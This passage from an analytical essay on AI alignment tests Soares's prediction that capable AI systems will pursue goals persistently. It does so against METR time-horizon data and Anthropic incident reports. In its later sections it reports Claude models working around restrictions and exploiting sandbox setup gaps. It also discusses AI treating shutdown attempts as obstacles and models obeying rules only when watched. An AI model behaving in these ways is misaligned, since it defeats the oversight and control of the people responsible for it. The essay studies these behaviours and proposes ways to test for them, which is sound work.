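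One reader gave a better reason to think the study matters. If training produced a powerful general planner with the wrong target, its failures should be consistent, because a good planner can work out what its target requires and should rarely act at random. Varied failures are therefore some evidence that training did not produce such a planner. The evidence is weak because a question with one right answer gives a model little opportunity to pursue a different target. It bears mainly on Soares's second claim, that the target may differ from the one in training. His first claim is about systems that *succeed* reliably, and a model that finishes 95% of its long tasks could still fail differently in each of the other 5%.

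The dispute was partly about terminology. A comment from the authors' side said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. Sohl-Dickstein had earlier suggested, according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, that the capability a system applies to an objective is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. If a small company has 10 units of capability and applies 90% of them coherently, it applies 9 units to its objective. A large company with 1,000 units that applies only 30% coherently applies 300. So a system can become less coherent as it grows and still become much better at achieving its objective.

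### Longer tasks

Models were bad at long tasks when Soares made his prediction, but they have improved very quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the usual measure of this ability in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's *time horizon* is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's old estimate, that horizons doubled every seven months, and puts more recent growth at about tenfold a year, which means doubling in less than four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities that matter for AI research are still improving rapidly and are becoming harder to measure.

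Suppose a model has a horizon of 24 hours and is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. It then has about a 97% chance of getting through each hour. It would complete an eight-hour task about 79% of the time, and would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 20 minutes or less. To double its horizon, developers would have to halve its hourly failure rate, either by making it make fewer mistakes or by making it better at noticing and repairing them.

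By "wanting", Soares means only the second of these, recovering from mistakes, while Cunningham's lookup-table theory would attribute longer time horizons to the first, making fewer mistakes. The time horizon doesn't distinguish the two, but you could do so by introducing the same unexpected fault into the work of an older and a newer model and comparing how often each gets back on course. If the newer model recovers no more often than the older one but usually finishes when there is no fault, its longer horizon is due to making fewer mistakes.

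The trend may also exaggerate how well models cope with surprises. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) cites a report in MIT Technology Review that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Soares's argument is about unforeseen obstacles, which are common in real projects, so the shorter figures are more relevant to his prediction. Even so, models can now do far longer tasks than in 2023, so it is fair to ask whether they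 have started to behave as he expected.

### When something is in the way

Soares's most specific prediction was that a persistent system would treat people's attempts to stop it as one more obstacle. A restriction is a milder obstacle of the same kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal effects on the outside world, in which Claude models worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

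This is roughly what Soares would expect, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only answer questions and never push towards a result. But it supports his first claim more than his second. In a separate set of incidents, Anthropic found that the models only tried to solve the exercises it had set them, and sometimes tried to stop. Their target came from the instructions, as Christiano would say, but they pursued it by means that the people who wrote the instructions didn't want. Such behaviour can do harm even when a model has no hidden goal.

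Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through records of recent tests that the company ran inside a sandbox, software meant to keep a model away from outside systems. The search found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox, although models did use gaps left by setup mistakes. This could mean that the models don't try to break through a clear barrier, or only that they couldn't.

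A better test of Soares's prediction would give an older and a newer model long tasks and tell both to respect a restriction that is easy to get round. If the newer model could do longer tasks but broke fewer restrictions, its skill would have grown without the growing resistance to the people in charge that made the prediction worrying. The models mustn't suspect they are being tested, because a model that respected restrictions only when it thought someone was checking would get the same result.

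A count of incidents wouldn't settle the question. Longer tasks give a model more chances to ignore a restriction, so incidents could become more common even if models were no more inclined to ignore restrictions than before. Suppose a model ignores a restriction on 3% of the occasions when one is in its way, independently each time. It will do so at least once in about 14% of tasks with five such occasions, and in about 60% of tasks with thirty.
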